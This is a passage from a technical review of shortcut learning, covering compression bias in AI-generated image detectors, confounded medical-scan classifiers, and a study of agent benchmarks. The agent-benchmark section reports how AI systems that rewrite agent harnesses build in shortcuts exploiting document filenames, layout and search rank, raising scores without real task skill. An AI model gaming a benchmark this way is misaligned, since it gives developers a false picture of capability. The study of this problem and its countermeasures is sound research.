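Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, avoided this problem by starting with uncompressed photographs. They trained detectors on 800 real and 800 generated images and measured how compression changed the predicted probability that an image was generated. Let $\bar\Delta_l^{\text{real}}$ and $\bar\Delta_l^{\text{gen}}$ be the average changes for real and generated images at compression level $l$, and $L$ the set of levels. Their bias score is

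$$\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\left|\bar\Delta_l^{\text{real}}+\bar\Delta_l^{\text{gen}}\right|$$

If compression only makes a detector less certain, the scores of real images rise and those of generated images fall, so the changes largely cancel. If it pushes both classes towards the same answer, the changes add up, to a maximum of 2. The combined change was 0.053 when both classes had random JPEG quality in training, 1.059 when only the real images were compressed, and 0.876 when only the generated images were. With random quality in both classes, accuracy also stayed high whatever the quality settings of the real and generated images.

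Neither study compares equalising with randomising directly. Together they suggest that randomising is better when uncompressed originals are available, because the detector also learns to handle other quality settings. If the photographs are already JPEG-compressed, a designer could combine the two approaches by compressing the generated images to match them, then compressing both classes again at random qualities.

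Equalising works only if the designer knows everything that differs. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saves every image with the same JPEG process and quantisation tables, but this cannot remove the traces of earlier compression that only some images had. Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, found a less obvious difference in datasets that match each photograph with a near-identical generated copy. The copies contain more fine detail than the photographs, probably because the generator restores detail that JPEG had removed. One detector caught 93% of the copies, but far fewer after the researchers removed a little of the finest detail. They fix this by transferring the photograph's fine detail to its copy.

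Randomising has a similar limit, since it covers only the distortions the designer includes. Ricker and colleagues tested six published detectors with JPEG compression, WebP compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale. None was completely unbiased, and three reacted more strongly to WebP than to JPEG, perhaps because their training data contained no WebP images.

Unequal formats can also distort tests of robustness. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026), one detector appeared to improve under heavy compression, with its AUC rising by 0.022. Saving both classes at quality 95 beforehand halved this improvement. Almost all of the rest came from one generator, whose small, enlarged images interacted oddly with compression.

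For its tests, *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) compressed GenImage's generated images to a quality close to that of the photographs in that dataset.

### Medical scans with the correlation reversed

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) tested remedies for confounding in two kinds of scan. In chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, and the confound was the patient's sex. In retinal scans, the task was to detect drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the confound was an artificial filter that weakened a narrow band of spatial frequencies. The filter resembles a radio channel whose echoes weaken part of a signal's spectrum.

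They selected the training images so that the confound matched the label in 95% of cases, and used three test sets. The original set was the dataset's own, without the 95% tie. The balanced set had no correlation between the confound and the label. The inverted set reversed the correlation, so that 95% of its images had combinations that were rare in training. Reversing it is the medical equivalent of swapping channels between classes. The table gives AUC:

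| Method | X-rays: original | Balanced | Inverted | Retina: original | Balanced | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
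| MINE | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The original retinal test would not have revealed the problem, because none of its images had the filter. The confound was therefore constant and had little effect on how the network ranked them. On the inverted X-rays, a network that used only the patient's sex would have scored an AUC of about 0.05. The ordinary network's 0.46 suggests it had also learned something about the disease.

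Rebalancing repeats training images with rare combinations until the confound no longer predicts the label. Adversarial training discourages features from which a second classifier could identify the confound. The other two methods divide the network's features into a group $z_1$ for the disease and a group $z_2$ for the confound, and train with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)$$

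where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss for both labels, $D$ measures how strongly the two groups depend on each other, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Distance correlation is one such measure, and is zero only when the groups are independent. MINE uses an extra neural network to estimate their mutual information.

Distance correlation did little for the X-rays by itself but was among the best methods after rebalancing, possibly because of a conflict between the penalty and accuracy. When disease and sex agree in 95% of the data, any features that predict both correctly must depend on each other, and the penalty discourages that dependence. Rebalancing removes this conflict. But MINE did well without rebalancing, so the conflict cannot be the whole explanation. MINE also needed several times as many passes through the data.

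Müller and Berens also measured how well a simple classifier could identify the confound from the disease features. For the retinal filter, its accuracy was 84% after ordinary training and 80% after rebalancing, but 55% with distance correlation and rebalancing, and 53% with MINE. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Rebalancing had mostly stopped the network from using the filter to predict disease, but its disease features still contained information about the filter. Later training on confounded data might bring the shortcut back more easily.

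### Document layouts in agent benchmarks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as search. Its harness is the program around the model, including the instructions, memory and search procedure. Developers now use other AI systems to rewrite harnesses and raise benchmark scores without changing the model. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this process can write a shortcut into the harness, and that testing on new tasks from the same benchmark does not expose it.

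They built a benchmark called Syn-Ledger, with 320 arithmetic questions about invented accounts. Each question comes with twelve documents, two of which contain the figures needed for the answer. Five features help to mark those two:

- a short, regular filename;
- a location near the top of the folder structure;
- a high rank in search results;
- the needed record near the start of the document;
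- a Markdown table instead of another file format.

Each of the five features is present in seven eighths of the needed documents and only half of the others, but the combination is much more informative. Each block of 32 questions has 64 needed documents and 320 others. Each feature is missing from eight of the needed documents, so at least 24 of them have all five features, compared with only 10 of the others. A document with all five is therefore needed at least 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a document chosen at random.

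In the neutralised version, every combination of features is equally common among the needed documents and the rest. The questions, answers, accounting records and tools stay the same. With the initial harness, accuracy fell from 81.89% to 15.22%.

Part of this fall is probably because the search is harder. The agent can open files only six times per question, and each opening shows three of a document's six records. In the neutralised version, one of the two needed documents always has the relevant record in its second half, which takes an extra opening. In the released version, this happens for only a quarter of the questions.

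To allow for the difference in difficulty, Zhu and colleagues compare each rewritten harness $H$ with the initial harness $H_0$ on both versions. If $R$ is accuracy, the part of the improvement that depends on the shortcuts is

$$\Delta=\big[R_{\text{released}}(H)-R_{\text{released}}(H_0)\big]-\big[R_{\text{neutral}}(H)-R_{\text{neutral}}(H_0)\big]$$

The results on 208 questions kept back for the final test were:

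| Harness | Released version | Neutralised version | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 81.89% | 15.22% | – |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% | +8.65 |
| CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% | −17.79 |

HarnessEvolve, an existing method, had the highest score on the released version, but most of its 11.70-point improvement disappeared without the shortcuts. CHASE, Zhu and colleagues' own method, uses a second AI system to search for changes in presentation that reduce the improvement, then requires later harnesses to keep their improvement under those changes. Its negative $\Delta$ arises partly because a harness has far more room to improve from 15% than from 82%. HarnessEvolve had the same extra room on the neutralised version, so its small improvement there is stronger evidence that it relied on the shortcuts.

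Syn-Ledger also has five placebo changes, which alter details that should not matter: line endings, the order of metadata, spaces at the ends of lines, section labels, and the order of unneeded documents low in the search results. Zhu and colleagues use them only to check the benchmark's construction. They recompute every answer after each change, which confirms that rewriting the files has not altered the task. Running the agents on the placebo versions would add a control. If accuracy also fell there, the agents would be sensitive to any change in the files rather than specifically to the features that mark the needed documents.

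The evidence from a real benchmark is less clear. OfficeQA asks questions about US Treasury documents, and on 49 of them an early CHASE harness scored 8.16 points higher than the initial harness. When the search tool returned the same text under a different, nested field name, the CHASE harness scored 5.10 points lower than the initial one. With two runs per question, these differences amount to eight more correct runs out of 98 in the first case and five fewer in the second. In a repeat with 24 new questions and five runs each, the improvement also fell, by 14 points.

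In a follow-up, Zhu and colleagues moved the units and notes from their usual position near tables as well as changing the field, and the harness's score did not change any further. The results therefore show sensitivity to the format of the search results but not to the position of the notes, although Zhu and colleagues suggest that the harness relied on that position. Sensitivity to the format counts as a shortcut if the field name only happens to be the same throughout one release, but not if the tool guarantees that the name will never change, because the harness can then safely rely on it.

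### Where the analogy is weak

Radio engineers can usually simulate a new channel without changing the label, and they have physical models and measurements to help them choose which distribution of channels to use. JPEG compression comes close to this because it is a known procedure with an adjustable quality setting.

Image backgrounds have no model comparable to a channel model. The distribution of backgrounds in Yadav and colleagues' work depends on their prompts and on what the image generator can produce, and they acknowledge that their results are sensitive to the quality and variety of its output. A patient's sex is even harder to randomise, because a designer cannot change it for each scan the way a simulator can generate a new channel. Rebalancing can only reuse the rare combinations already in the data.

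In their work on document layouts, Zhu and colleagues could neutralise every shortcut they had put into Syn-Ledger because they had built it. Nobody has a list of the shortcuts in OfficeQA. Zhu and colleagues prove a limit on how much improvement could still depend on undiscovered shortcuts, but the proof assumes that the search finds the most damaging change allowed. In practice, the AI system suggests eight changes per round and the researchers test two of them, so a search that finds no damaging change is only weak evidence that no shortcut remains.
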